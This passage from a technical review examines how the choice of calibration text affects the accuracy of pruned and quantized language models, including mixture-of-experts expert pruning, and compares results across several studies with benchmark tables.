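At 60% sparsity, calibrating on MetaMath instead of C4 raises Llama-3.1-8B's mathematics retention by 5.5 points under Wanda and by 37.7 under SparseGPT. Across the four single sources, the totals differ by at most 0.9 points under Wanda and 10.0 under SparseGPT. The two methods are closer on Qwen2.5-7B, where the totals differ by up to 10.3 points under Wanda and 15.2 under SparseGPT.

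A plausible reason that results vary more with SparseGPT than with Wanda is that SparseGPT also uses the calibration text to correct the surviving weights. Xu and colleagues offer this explanation but say that the difference in spread doesn't prove it, and that a test would have to intervene directly on the deletion and correction steps. One such experiment would use one text to choose which weights to delete and another to calculate the corrections.

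Their results do contain a hint in its favour. When both methods were calibrated on C4 at 60% sparsity, SparseGPT kept more general ability than Wanda but less coding ability on all three models. On Llama-3.1-70B, for example, SparseGPT retained 80.2% of general ability against Wanda's 76.3%, and 30.2% of coding ability against Wanda's 37.9%. One would expect this if the corrections fitted the surviving weights to web text at the expense of code.

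### Pruning without any text

Pruning with even a badly chosen calibration text works far better than pruning with none. At 60% sparsity, magnitude pruning, which uses no calibration text, kept a total of 9.5% on Llama-3.1-8B, 14.5% on Qwen2.5-7B and 35.5% on Llama-3.1-70B. The worst of the four single sources, under either calibrated method, kept 34.0%, 47.6% and 61.9%, respectively.

In the magnitude pruning results, the 20.4% commonsense retention for Llama-3.1-8B looks wrong, because random guessing on PIQA and ARC-Easy should leave roughly 45%. Raising it to 45% would lift the total only to about 16%, so the comparison still holds.

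Calibrating on C4 preserved much of Llama-3.1-8B's general ability and commonsense, but almost none of its coding ability. Wanda with C4 kept 1.3% of it and SparseGPT with C4 kept 0.4%, compared with 1.2% for magnitude pruning.

Calibration text only partly explains why coding and mathematics suffer most. Magnitude pruning uses no calibration text, yet on Llama-3.1-70B it kept 52% of general ability and only 15% each of coding and mathematical ability. Both skills require long answers that a single mistake can make wrong, and guessing scores almost nothing, so they would probably fail first under any kind of damage. Calibrating on C4 leaves that weakness in place, whereas mathematics text can reverse it. SparseGPT with MetaMath kept 68% of the 70B model's mathematical ability.

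### Which property of the text matters

Xu and colleagues looked for measurable properties of a calibration source that would predict its effect. They correlated six properties of the 15 sources with retention of four skills under two pruning methods at 40% sparsity. With 48 correlations, a few could look significant by chance.

Only one correlation remained significant after correction for multiple tests. Under Wanda, sources with a larger share of repeated four-word sequences preserved less general ability, with a rank correlation of −0.79. The result held with any one source left out. About 92% of four-word sequences in the MBPP calibration set were repeats, compared with 1% in DCLM. Wanda's norm adds up activity over all tokens, so repeated phrases could plausibly inflate the scores of the few inputs they activate. But the most repetitive sources are also narrow collections of programming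 or quiz questions, and with 15 sources it is hard to separate the effect of repetition from the effect of narrow content.

The evidence for a second pattern is weaker, because none of the correlations remained significant after the correction. Text that was hard for the original model to predict, such as web pages, tended to go with better general ability, and predictable text, such as worked mathematics, with better mathematics or coding.

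### Matching the text to the subject

He et al. chose calibration text to suit a particular skill. They pruned two instruction-tuned models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with SparseGPT at 50% sparsity and with Wanda in the 4:8 pattern, and quantized the same models to 4 bits with GPTQ and AWQ. They calibrated with WikiText or one of three question sets: CommonsenseQA, MathQA or CodeQA.

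The SparseGPT results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct are typical. Apart from perplexity, these are raw scores in per cent, not retention:

| Calibration text | Perplexity | Commonsense | Mathematics | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| uncompressed model | 15.37 | 65.63 | 38.98 | 43.03 |
| WikiText | 20.15 | 41.85 | 19.18 | 15.34 |
| CommonsenseQA | 22.42 | 45.23 | 17.45 | 13.76 |
| MathQA | 23.87 | 39.62 | 23.56 | 14.21 |
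| CodeQA | 23.14 | 38.95 | 16.82 | 19.28 |

In all eight combinations of model and method, calibrating on a question set instead of WikiText improved the corresponding skill and worsened the other two. WikiText always gave the best perplexity, so a researcher who chose calibration text by perplexity would have picked it every time, even though it was never the best text for any of the three skills.

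Matching helped much less here than in the tests at 40% sparsity. Pruning with WikiText lowered the Llama model's coding score by 27.7 points, and using CodeQA instead recovered 3.9 of them, or 14%. MathQA recovered 22% of the loss in mathematics. Heavier pruning probably explains some of the difference. The choice of texts may explain more, since Xu and colleagues calibrated on training questions from the same collections as their tests. The two studies also found different side effects. GSM8K and MetaMath improved coding relative to Wikipedia at 60% sparsity, whereas MathQA left it slightly worse than WikiText did. Mathematical texts evidently differ a good deal in which skills they preserve.

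Averaged over both models, calibrating on matching text raised mathematics scores by 4.4 points and coding scores by 3.9 for the pruned models, and by 6.2 and 6.4 points for the quantized ones. These averages come from the results table because some percentages in He and colleagues' discussion don't match it. The quantized scores need caution. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 50.9% on coding before compression but 62.1% after AWQ with WikiText. Rounding weights should not raise a coding score by 11 points, so the two scores may come from different test conditions. The shares of recovered loss given above are therefore also approximate.

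### C4 and coding

He and colleagues recommend C4 for preserving code, which seems to conflict with Xu and colleagues' finding that calibrating with C4 destroyed coding ability at 60% sparsity.

The coding advantage behind the recommendation of C4 is smaller than He and colleagues' discussion suggests. The discussion gives the Llama model a coding score of 44.29% when calibrated with C4 and 34.83% with Wikipedia text, but the results table lists 35.80% and 34.83% for GPTQ. For the pruned models, C4's lead over WikiText is between 0.3 and 0.5 points. The comparison also includes only general text, and with SparseGPT, the model scored higher when calibrated with CodeQA (19.28%) than with C4 (15.88%).

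C4 was a reasonable choice among general sources at 50% sparsity, but the pruned model still lost most of its coding ability. It scored 15.88%, which is 37% of the uncompressed model's score and not far from the 43% that Xu and colleagues measured with Wanda at the same sparsity. In their SparseGPT tests at 40%, C4 and WikiText-2 were almost equal on coding, at 72.0% and 72.3%. But at 60%, C4 kept less coding ability than Wikipedia on all three models under both methods.

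A likely explanation is that light pruning removes mostly weights that matter little for any text. At higher sparsity, the method has to remove weights that matter for some inputs, and which ones it removes depends increasingly on the calibration text. Calibrating on C4 can therefore seem harmless at moderate sparsity but fail at high sparsity.

*A Free Lunch in LLM Compression* (2025), a study that readjusts the surviving weights after pruning, reports that calibrating on the code collection OpenCode instead of C4 raised the HumanEval score by 60%. The choice of text did not change the study's main conclusions about pruning methods, so C4 can be a fair basis for comparing methods even though it can be a poor choice for a model that has to program.

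### Length, number, format and difficulty

He and colleagues also varied the length of the calibration sequences from 128 to 2,048 tokens. With SparseGPT, short sequences reduced the mathematics score by 25.5%. Unless they used more sequences to compensate, the calibration set also contained fewer tokens in total, so the drop may reflect the amount of text rather than the sequence length.

As the number of calibration sequences rose from 16 to 256, gains in most skills diminished beyond 64 to 128. Small sets hurt pruning more than AWQ, and too few sequences cut the Llama model's mathematics score by 17.9% under SparseGPT. Coding scores in quantized models sometimes fell as sequences were added. With AWQ, the Llama model scored 46.4% after 16 sequences and 38.7% after 128. With GPTQ, the Qwen model fell from 57.7% to 34.0%. More ordinary prose could in principle tune a model away from code,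 but AWQ uses the sequences only to set scales, and an eight-point drop from that alone would be surprising, so noise in the coding tests is at least as plausible an explanation.

Much larger calibration sets did not help AWQ either. Going from 512 to 4,096 sequences left the mathematics score at about 35% and lowered the coding score from 40.2% to 38.8%. Lengthening the sequences from about 4,000 tokens to 32,000 lowered the coding score from 39.0% to 36.2%.

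The format of the questions made more difference. He and colleagues presented CommonsenseQA as questions alone, questions with answers, and questions with answers and explicit reasoning. The version with reasoning worked best for every method. With GPTQ, the Llama model scored 68.3% on commonsense using this version, against 63.2% using questions alone. With AWQ, the Qwen model scored 51.8% on mathematics using this version, against 47.3% using ordinary pretraining text, even though the questions were not about mathematics. The uncompressed Qwen model scored only 48.3%, so this result is open to the same doubt as the model's coding score.

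Calibrating on harder problems also preserved more reasoning, but it worsened general prediction. With SparseGPT on the Llama model, a hard set raised the mathematics score by 8.4% relative to WikiText and worsened perplexity by 12.1%. A set of mixed difficulty kept most of the benefit, raising the score by 7.2% and worsening perplexity by 4.2%. The gain from hard problems is about 1.6 points on the mathematics score, less than half the gain from MathQA, so subject seems to matter more than difficulty for pruning.

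### When pruning removes whole parts

The skills a model keeps after structured pruning can depend heavily on the method, even when the calibration text comes from the same source. In *NIRVANA*, Ai, Wei and colleagues (2025) removed about 20% of Llama-3.1-8B with several methods, most of them calibrated on 32 passages of 128 tokens from BookCorpus, a collection of books. With three existing methods, the model kept 75% to 85% of its HellaSwag score, but its MBPP score fell from 48.6% to between 3.4% and 4.4%. With the new method, NIRVANA, and text from the same source, it scored 23.8% on MBPP. NIRVANA ranks attention heads and neurons by their effect on the model's output and removes a larger share of the neurons than of the heads.

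Part of that advantage could have come from the calibration text, because Ai and colleagues drew several random batches of passages for NIRVANA and kept the one whose pruned model stayed closest to the original's predictions. To check, they used the same selection procedure with an older method, LLM-Pruner. Its MBPP score doubled from 4.4% to 8.8%, still far behind NIRVANA's, while its score on a set of arithmetic word problems dropped from 22.3% to 16.0%. Choosing different passages from the same collection of books can therefore improve one skill and weaken another.

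A short round of training on instructions restored some of the lost coding ability without any change to the calibration text, bringing the model pruned with LLM-Pruner to 25.2% on MBPP. Conversely, calibrating on suitable text does not guarantee that a pruned model keeps its skills. *WUSPruner* (2026) reports a 25% structured compression of Qwen3.5-9B, calibrated on mathematics and code. The average on six tests of commonsense and knowledge fell from 69.3% to 43.5% with a structured form of Wanda, and to 49.1% with the paper's own method. Without a matching run on general text, it is unclear how much of that drop the specialised calibration set caused.

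Incoherent text can work better as calibration data than coherent text. Ai and colleagues compared three passages. Calibrating on a jumble of names and titles from a fantasy novel led to a WikiText perplexity of 105, while a coherent passage about the Crusades led to 223. Three passages are too few to support a general rule, but the pruning method uses only activations and gradients, so text that makes no sense to a person can still exercise the parts of the network that matter.

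## Calibration text and the accuracy of quantized models

A model pruned with unsuitable calibration text can lose a whole skill. Quantization keeps every weight but stores it less precisely, and researchers have disagreed about whether the calibration text matters much for it. The early studies mostly tested 4-bit or 8-bit models on short questions, where quantization reduces accuracy only slightly. Later studies tested 3-bit models that reason at length and found that the choice of calibration text had much larger effects.

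### The dispute over short tests

Williams and Aletras designed their 2023 study to vary only the calibration set for each combination of model and compression method. They compressed nine LLaMA, Vicuna and OPT models with two pruning methods in the 2:4 pattern and two 4-bit quantization methods, GPTQ and SpQR, which keeps outlier weights at higher precision. They ran each combination with 50 calibration sets, drawing ten random, non-overlapping sets from each of five English sources, and produced 1,800 compressed models.

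They concluded that accuracy can vary substantially with the calibration set, but their most striking examples came from pruning. On RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, LLaMA-7B scored anywhere from 52.7% to 61.7% after SparseGPT, depending only on the sample of C4. RTE has fewer questions than the other tests, so its scores are also noisier. Quantized models varied far less. LLaMA-7B averaged 64.3% before compression and the following afterwards:

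| Method | Worst source (%) | Best source (%) | Standard deviation across ten samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPTQ | 63.1 | 63.3 | 0.2–0.3 |
| SpQR | 63.8 | 64.1 | 0.1–0.2 |
| SparseGPT | 52.0 | 54.0 | 0.4–0.5 |
| Wanda | 52.2 | 52.7 | 0.2–0.3 |

Paglieri, Dash and colleagues (2024), in *Outliers and Calibration Sets have Diminishing Effect on Quantization of Modern LLMs*, replied that the choice of calibration text hardly affects newer models. They compared OPT-6.7B with five later models: three generations of Llama, Mistral 7B and the larger Command-R 35B. They quantized the weights to 4 bits with GPTQ and AWQ, and used SmoothQuant to quantize weights and activations to 8 bits.

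The calibration sets were much more extreme than five kinds of English prose. One came from RedPajama, an open reproduction of LLaMA's training data, and another consisted of random punctuation marks. Others used the full test sets of ARC-Challenge and PIQA, answers included, or the same sentences in many languages.

Calibrating GPTQ on random punctuation badly damaged OPT-6.7B, while the other five models did about as well with punctuation as with RedPajama. Calibrating on the test questions and their answers did not improve accuracy on those questions by a statistically significant amount. Paglieri and colleagues attribute OPT's weakness to extreme activations, which they suspect came from training in FP16, a 16-bit number format. The other models used bfloat16, which handles very large values better. In support of this explanation, rounding weights and activations to 8 bits without calibration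 text also hurt only OPT-6.7B.

Paglieri and colleagues also questioned the earlier study's statistics, noting that most of the differences it reported are within two standard deviations. The table supports this for quantization but not for SparseGPT, where the best and worst sources are at least four standard deviations apart on LLaMA-7B and six on Vicuna-7B.

Two standard deviations is also a stricter test than it sounds, because each source's average covers ten samples and so its uncertainty is only about a third of the standard deviation. With GPTQ, Vicuna-7B averaged 62.7% after calibration on news articles and 63.2% after calibration on RedPajama. That half-point gap is probably real, but few users would care about it.

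The two studies therefore agree about quantization more than their conclusions suggest. On LLaMA-7B, 4-bit GPTQ lowered accuracy by about one point whichever calibration text was used, so a better text could recover at most about one point. Neither study went below 4 bits or tested quantized models on long answers. The AWQ paper's 3-bit perplexity tests and He and colleagues' mathematics and coding scores suggest that both omissions matter.

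Short tests can also miss large losses. In *ThinkBit*, Sukthanker and Cameron (2026) quantized Qwen3-1.7B to about 2 bits in several stages, then left stages out to see which mattered. The average on seven question-answering tests stayed between 53.7% and 54.8%, but accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems that the model has to work through in writing, fell from 43.0% to between 28.4% and 37.0%. They varied the procedure, not the calibration text, but a comparison of calibration texts that used only the seven short tests could miss a loss of the same size.

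### What reasoning models changed

Before it answers, a reasoning model writes out a long chain of intermediate steps, often more than 10,000 tokens for a hard contest problem. In *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models with 1.5 billion to 70 billion weights on mathematics, science and programming.

With the best method, rounding weights and activations to 8 bits lowered accuracy by less than one point on average. Rounding only the weights to 4 bits usually lowered it by a point or two. At 3 bits, the best method left a 32-billion-weight model 3.2 points less accurate and the smallest model 10.7 points less accurate. Accuracy fell more on harder problems. When Liu and colleagues rounded the 32-billion-weight model's weights, activations and stored intermediate results to 4 bits, it lost 4.2 points on AIME contest problems, 1.4 on MATH-500 and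 none on grade-school problems.

They then varied the text on the smallest model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. One calibration set came from WikiText. The other contained the uncompressed model's own solutions to problems from NuminaMath, a mathematics collection. The uncompressed model averaged 48.72% on five tests, and the quantized versions scored as follows:

| Method | What it rounds | WikiText (%) | Own mathematics (%) | Gain (points) |
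|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTQ | weights to 3 bits | 28.25 | 38.07 | 9.8 |
| AWQ | weights to 3 bits | 32.76 | 34.56 | 1.8 |
| SmoothQuant | weights, activations and cache to 8 bits | 46.11 | 46.97 | 0.9 |
| KVQuant (simplified) | cache to 4 bits | 47.34 | 47.70 | 0.4 |
| FlatQuant | weights, activations and cache to 4 bits | 38.39 | 38.55 | 0.2 |

The cache stores each token's keys and values, which are intermediate results that the model reuses when it processes later tokens. FlatQuant learns transformations that even out very large activations before rounding.

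Calibrating on mathematical text instead of WikiText avoided almost half of the loss under GPTQ and about a ninth under AWQ. AWQ was 4.5 points ahead when both methods used WikiText, but GPTQ was 3.5 points ahead when both used mathematical text. The choice of calibration text can therefore change which quantization method scores higher.

Under GPTQ, the MATH-500 score rose from 49.4% to 71.6%, and the score on the grade-school problems rose from 57.5% to 75.7%. The programming score also rose, from 3.7% to 9.3%, although the calibration set contained no programming problems. Only the score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell, from 27.3% to 23.7%. Each question has four answer choices, so both scores are close to the 25% expected from guessing.

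To explain the difference between methods, Liu and colleagues compared the activations that the two texts produce. The same few channels were large for both, so a method that uses only the size of each channel gets much the same information from an encyclopedia as from a proof. But the overall patterns of activation were clearly different. GPTQ's corrections depend on those patterns, and here the difference lowered its accuracy by ten points.

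In *Quantization Inflates Reasoning* (June 2026), Lian, Krichene and colleagues found a much larger effect. They quantized a reasoning version of Qwen3-4B to 3 bits with GPTQ, using five calibration sources: WikiText, C4, chat dialogues, the uncompressed model's reasoning about mathematics problems, and its reasoning about programming problems. Calibrating on either kind of reasoning gave higher accuracy and shorter answers than calibrating on any of the three general texts.

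| Qwen3-4B | Average accuracy (%) | Average reasoning length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| uncompressed | 73 | 8,500 |
| 3-bit GPTQ, WikiText | 28 | 30,000 |
| 3-bit GPTQ, own mathematical reasoning | 65 | 12,000 |

The model lost 45 points when calibrated with WikiText but only 8 with a different text, so at most 8 points of the loss were unavoidable for GPTQ at this precision. Lian and colleagues used no more than 100 questions per test, so noise could explain a difference of a few points, but not the 37-point difference between the two texts.

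Calibrating GPTQ on WikiText may even have been worse than using no text at all. Lian and colleagues also tested HQQ, a data-free method, and at 3 bits it averaged 55.4% on their reasoning tests. The uncompressed model scores almost the same in both comparisons, so the two averages seem to cover the same tests. If so, GPTQ with WikiText scored about 27 points lower than HQQ. In pruning, by contrast, even poorly chosen text works far better than none. One plausible reason is that data-free pruning removes weights that are essential to the model, whereas careful data-free rounding keeps every weight near its original value, and GPTQ's corrections can do harm when they fit the wrong text.

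Neither study shows which property of the text made the difference. Unlike WikiText, the successful calibration sets were about mathematics or programming, consisted of step-by-step reasoning, and were generated by the model itself. Testing a calibration set of textbook solutions written by people, or of encyclopedia articles written by the model, would help separate the effects of these properties.

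Some quantization methods lose considerable accuracy even with suitable calibration text. Lian and colleagues calibrated on mathematical reasoning text in all their main experiments. At 3 bits, GPTQ lost 5.4 points on Qwen3-4B's reasoning tests, while AWQ lost 26.8. AWQ lost only 3.3 points on three general tests, including HellaSwag and PIQA. Reasoning losses were smaller on the larger Qwen3-30B, at 0.1 points for GPTQ and 6.4 for AWQ.

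### How long reasoning fails at low precision

Reasoning models with reduced-precision weights often keep writing without making progress. In *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models*, Alimaskina, Rudas and colleagues (2026) read the full output of two Qwen3 models with 2-bit weights. On MATH-500, Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 92.4% to 17.2%, and it finished its reasoning on fewer than a quarter of the problems. Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell from 93.0% to 65.0% on MATH-500, but by less than half a percentage point on easy science questions.

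Alimaskina and colleagues distinguish two kinds of failure. In one, the model starts repeating itself before it answers. In the other, it answers, then keeps checking and restating the answer until it runs out of tokens. Across combinations of model and test, accuracy after 2-bit rounding tended to fall more where looping increased more (correlation −0.85).

These loops can cancel the speed gained from compression. In eight combinations where the 2-bit model was still partly useful, average reasoning length rose from about 1,800 tokens to 12,200. The 2-bit models generated each token faster than the originals but took roughly four times as long overall when handling one request at a time.

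Many loops are easy to detect. Alimaskina and colleagues stopped the model whenever a 20-token sequence appeared at least four times within 1,024 tokens. They accepted its answer if it had already given one, and otherwise passed the problem to the original 16-bit model. This raised Qwen3-8B's score on MATH-500 from 17.2% to 74.2%. Much of that gain came from the original model, so it is better evidence of how recognizable the failures are than of what the 2-bit model can do.

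A tight limit on output length can lead researchers to underestimate both how much accuracy a quantized model loses and how much extra text it generates. On GPQA-Diamond, raising the limit from 4,000 to 32,000 tokens made the original Qwen3-32B more accurate, while the 2-bit version generated much more text and scored about the same.

The same problems appear in milder form at higher precision. With mathematical calibration text, 3-bit GPTQ lengthened Qwen3-4B's reasoning by 49% on average, and 3-bit AWQ by 276%. Lian and colleagues compared the individual steps and found that the 3-bit GPTQ models repeated themselves more than the originals. Using 4-bit weights let Qwen3-4B write 1.2 to 1.4 times as many tokens per second, but it still took 292 seconds on one set of reasoning tasks, compared with 285 seconds uncompressed.

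On MBPP programming problems, three different prompts telling a model quantized to 3 bits to be brief shortened its reasoning but lowered accuracy by 5 to 11 points. Penalizing repeated tokens also tended to shorten the reasoning and lower accuracy. Changing the calibration text made the reasoning both shorter and more accurate.

### Why short calibration windows miss these failures

Calibration sequences usually have 2,048 tokens, but a reasoning model can generate 20,000 to solve a hard problem. Every new token depends on the keys and values of earlier ones, so early errors in a solution can affect everything that follows. A short calibration sequence contains no late steps, so a method that minimizes error on it does not account for how the model behaves 10,000 tokens into a solution.

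In *RECAP*, Ruan, Chen and colleagues (October 2026) measured how far a quantized model's predictions diverge from the original's on text longer than the calibration windows. They rounded weights, activations and cache to low precision, calibrated on windows of about 4,000 tokens, and had both models read the same text of about 8,000 tokens. The KL divergence between the two models' predictions, which is zero when the predictions are identical, was 0.14 nats per token over the first 1,000 tokens and 7.33 over the last 1,000. This means that the quantized model gave the tokens the original expected about 13% less probability on average at the start of the text, and roughly 1,500 times less at the end.

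The pattern reversed when calibration used a long text but corrected the model only on the second half. The divergence was 6.58 over the first 1,000 tokens and 0.17 over the last 1,000. The quantized model stayed close to the original only at the positions where calibration had corrected it.

In both tests the models read a fixed text, so none of the divergence came from the quantized model reading its own mistakes. But methods that round only the weights probably don't produce results this extreme. Liu and colleagues calibrated AWQ on sequences of just 512 tokens, and their smallest model lost only 1.4 points at 4 bits.

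FlatQuant is more sensitive to sequence length because of how Qwen models keep track of word order. They rotate each key by an angle that depends on its position in the text, which spreads very large values into neighbouring channels. Some of these values are enormous in the smaller Qwen models. A transformation that FlatQuant learns from the first 2,000 positions therefore fits later positions badly. When Liu and colleagues lengthened the calibration sequences from 2,000 tokens to 4,000 and then 8,000, the 1.5-billion-weight model's average rose from 32.5% to 38.4% and then 43.0%, though longer sequences may also have meant more text in total. By contrast, the subject of the text had almost no effect on FlatQuant's results.

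Correcting every position of a very long text at once takes a lot of computation. The RECAP method therefore works through the whole text one block of about 4,000 tokens at a time, while letting the model refer back to up to 12,000 earlier tokens. It also penalizes errors more heavily in cache entries that later tokens rely on more. The calibration text is reasoning generated by the original model.

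With weights, activations and cache at 4 bits, the 1.5-billion-weight model scored 79.4% on MATH-500 using Ruan and colleagues' method, compared with 66.1% using FlatQuant and 84.7% for the original model. It scored 77.8% without the extra penalty on cache errors, so most of the gain came from the changes in calibration text and history. Qwen3-4B improved from 32.8% to 48.6% on AIME problems. Gains on grade-school problems never exceeded 3.1 points, as expected if the benefit comes from preserving long chains of reasoning.

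At 2 bits, even long samples of good reasoning leave another gap between calibration and use. Calibration text written by the original model contains correct reasoning, but a quantized model in use has to continue from its own text, including its mistakes. The more it writes, the less its text resembles the calibration set.

In *Right on Q* (October 2026), Zheng, Xiong and colleagues observed this in Qwen3-1.7B. They calibrated the model at 2 bits on 4,096 windows of 2,048 tokens, 32 times the usual amount, and adjusted the weights during calibration. Repeated tokens made up 6.7% of the first 4,000 tokens of the calibrated model's answers and 21.1% of the text beyond 8,000 tokens.

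They then trained the model on answers it had written itself, with the original model supplying the correct prediction at every step. After 100 training steps, repetition was down to about 1% at every position. The stages had very different effects on MATH-500:

| Qwen3-1.7B at 2 bits | MATH-500 (%) |
|---|---|
| plain rounding | 2.4 |
| after calibration | 25.6 |
| after training on its own answers | 69.3 |
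| uncompressed | 90.1 |

Zheng and colleagues tested whether the source of the answers mattered by running the same training on ready-made answers with the same total number of tokens. The model scored 61.0%, compared with 69.4% when it trained on its own answers. The two runs used different sets of questions, which could explain part of the gap. Either way, most of the recovery came from training, which takes far more computation than ordinary post-training compression. The experiment suggests that at 2 bits, calibration on short windows cannot restore long reasoning, even with a lot of text.

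At 3 bits, calibration does much better. The calibrated Qwen3-4B scored 92.0% on MATH-500, against 94.9% uncompressed. On AIME problems, which need longer solutions, it scored 50.0%, against 70.4% uncompressed. Training on its own answers raised the AIME score to 62.6%.

### When the text matters

These experiments suggest that calibration text matters most when a method uses it to adjust weights, the precision is below 4 bits, and the task needs a long answer. They leave important gaps at 4 bits, the precision most people use, and at 2 bits. Liu and colleagues and Lian and colleagues varied GPTQ's calibration text only at 3 bits. With mathematical text, 4-bit GPTQ lost just 0.9 points on Qwen3-4B's reasoning tests, but neither group reported a WikiText result for comparison. None of these studies compared calibration texts directly at 2 bits.

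| Method | Precision | Task | Texts compared | Difference in accuracy | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTQ | 4-bit weights | short tests | five English sources | at most about 0.5 points | Williams and Aletras |
| GPTQ | 4-bit weights | short tests | RedPajama, random punctuation | large on OPT-6.7B, none detectable on five newer models | Paglieri and colleagues |
| SmoothQuant | 8-bit weights and activations | short tests | RedPajama, random punctuation | none detectable | Paglieri and colleagues |
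| SmoothQuant | 8-bit weights, activations and cache | long reasoning, 1.5B model | WikiText, own mathematics | 0.9 points | Liu and colleagues |
| FlatQuant | 4-bit weights, activations and cache | long reasoning, 1.5B model | WikiText, own mathematics | 0.2 points | Liu and colleagues |
| FlatQuant | 4-bit weights, activations and cache | long reasoning, 1.5B model | sequences of 2,000 and 8,000 tokens | 10.6 points | Liu and colleagues |
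| AWQ | 3-bit weights | long reasoning, 1.5B model | WikiText, own mathematics | 1.8 points | Liu and colleagues |
| GPTQ | 3-bit weights | long reasoning, 1.5B model | WikiText, own mathematics | 9.8 points | Liu and colleagues |
| GPTQ | 3-bit weights | long reasoning, Qwen3-4B | WikiText, own mathematics | 37 points | Lian and colleagues |

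## Removing experts from mixture-of-experts models

In a mixture-of-experts model, pruning can delete whole experts instead of individual weights. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 48 layers with 128 experts each. In every layer, a router scores the experts for the current token and sends the token to the eight with the highest scores. The layer's output is a weighted sum,

h(x) = Σ gₖ(x) fₖ(x),

where fₖ(x) is the output of expert k and gₖ(x) is the weight the router gives it. The weights of the eight chosen experts add up to 1, and the other 120 experts do nothing for that token.

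This design saves computation but not memory, because the next token may need any of the experts. vLLM's *Mixture of Experts (MoE) Compression with REAP Expert Pruning* lists an instruction-tuned version of the model at 56.9 GiB, or 29.9 GiB with half the experts removed. Removing one expert deletes about 4.7 million weights based on a single score.

### What the calibration text shows about an expert

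An expert produces output only for the tokens the router sends to it. With the usual 262,144 calibration tokens, the average expert in Qwen3-30B-A3B receives a sixteenth of them, or 16,384. An expert that the router uses on one token in 10,000 receives about 26. An expert may receive none if the calibration text leaves out its subject, and according to vLLM, pruning may then remove that expert as irrelevant.

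After experts are deleted, the router chooses among those that remain. *Is Retraining-Free Enough?* (2026) distinguishes three cases. If all the experts originally chosen for a token remain, the layer uses them as before. Most often, some have been deleted and the router replaces them with others. In the worst case, it has to replace all of them. The damage can therefore be very uneven across inputs. Deleting an expert that handles only Python, for example, hardly affects English prose.

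### The REAP score

The simplest importance score for an expert is the number of calibration tokens it receives. Another, expert activation norm (EAN), adds up the sizes of the expert's outputs over those tokens. Both favour experts that the model uses often on the calibration text.

Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues (2025), in *REAP the Experts*, derived a different score from the error that a deletion causes. Suppose the router replaces expert j with expert i. Apart from a smaller effect from rescaling the other experts' weights, the layer's output changes by at most

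gⱼ(‖fⱼ‖ + ‖fᵢ‖).

The replacement varies from token to token, so the REAP score uses only the part that belongs to expert j:

Sⱼ = (1/Nⱼ) Σ gⱼ(x) ‖fⱼ(x)‖,

where the sum covers the Nⱼ tokens that the router sent to expert j. REAP deletes the experts with the lowest scores in each layer and leaves the others unchanged.

Suppose a calibration set has 10,000 tokens. Expert A is a generalist and expert B specializes in code. For simplicity, assume each expert has the same router weight and output size on all its tokens.

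| Expert | Tokens received | Router weight | Output size | EAN score | REAP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 0.1 | 2 | 2,000 | 0.2 |
| B, on ten tokens of real code | 10 | 0.4 | 5 | 50 | 2.0 |
| B, on ten stray brackets | 10 | 0.05 | 2 | 20 | 0.1 |

Counting tokens ranks expert A far above expert B, and so does EAN. REAP divides by the number of tokens each expert receives, so B scores ten times as high as A if B's ten tokens are real code. But if B receives only stray brackets, which it handles weakly, REAP deletes B first. The division protects a rarely used expert only when the calibration text includes some of what that expert is for. If an expert receives no tokens, there is nothing to average, and a program that records its score as zero will delete it.

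### Code or web pages

Lasby and colleagues calibrated several methods on either C4 or evol-codealpaca, a collection of programming instructions with answers. They then tested the pruned models on writing programs and on eight multiple-choice tests. Qwen3-30B-A3B scored as follows, in per cent:

| Experts removed | Method | Coding, code text | Coding, C4 | Multiple choice, code text | Multiple choice, C4 |
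|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | uncompressed | 55.8 | 55.8 | 72.1 | 72.1 |
| 25% | token count | 55.3 | 0.0 | 60.0 | 70.9 |
| 25% | EAN | 55.4 | 0.0 | 60.3 | 71.3 |
| 25% | REAP | 55.1 | 50.8 | 66.5 | 70.2 |
| 50% | token count | 45.2 | 0.0 | 48.3 | 54.5 |
| 50% | EAN | 53.0 | 0.0 | 49.3 | 66.7 |
| 50% | REAP | 54.1 | 21.7 | 50.3 | 58.0 |

Removing a quarter of the experts using EAN, with C4 as the calibration text, lowered multiple-choice scores by less than one point, but the model could no longer write a working program. Someone who ran only the multiple-choice tests would have missed this. When the calibration text was code, removing the same share of experts with the same method lowered the coding score by 0.4 points, so almost all of the coding loss came from the choice of calibration text.

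When REAP removed 25% of the experts, its protection of rare experts preserved most of the model's coding ability, even with C4 as the calibration set. When it removed half, again with C4, the model scored 8.7 points lower on multiple choice than with EAN, probably because REAP had kept some specialists instead of widely used experts.

The protection is not dependable. On another model, ERNIE-4.5-21B, removing a quarter of the experts with REAP resulted in a coding score of 51.2% when calibrated on code but only 13.3% when calibrated on C4. Mixtral-8x7B was less sensitive to the calibration text, scoring 26.3% with code and 23.0% with C4. It has only eight experts per layer and uses two per token, so each expert receives a quarter of the tokens on average and fewer experts go unmeasured.

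HC-SMoE, which merges experts, provides a partial check on this explanation because it runs every expert on every calibration token, whether or not the router would have chosen that expert. When it halved the number of experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B, calibrating on C4 gave a higher coding score (44.9%) than calibrating on code (36.4%). But on ERNIE, the coding score was 27.0% with code and zero with C4, so measuring every expert is not always enough.

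REAP gave its best results on very large models. Lasby and colleagues pruned Qwen3-Coder-480B using calibration data that mixed programming instructions, function calls and records of software agents at work. With half its experts removed, the model's coding average fell only from 63.6% to 61.9%. When token count determined which experts to remove, the average fell to 1.0%.

The same REAP model lost more on general knowledge. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering dozens of academic subjects, fell from 85.0% to 69.6%. That model was not calibrated with C4, but results for Qwen3-30B-A3B suggest that the calibration text caused only part of the drop. Removing 25% of that model's experts with REAP lowered its MMLU score by 10.6 points with code text and 4.3 with C4. Removing 50% lowered it by 28.3 points with code text and 26.2 with C4.

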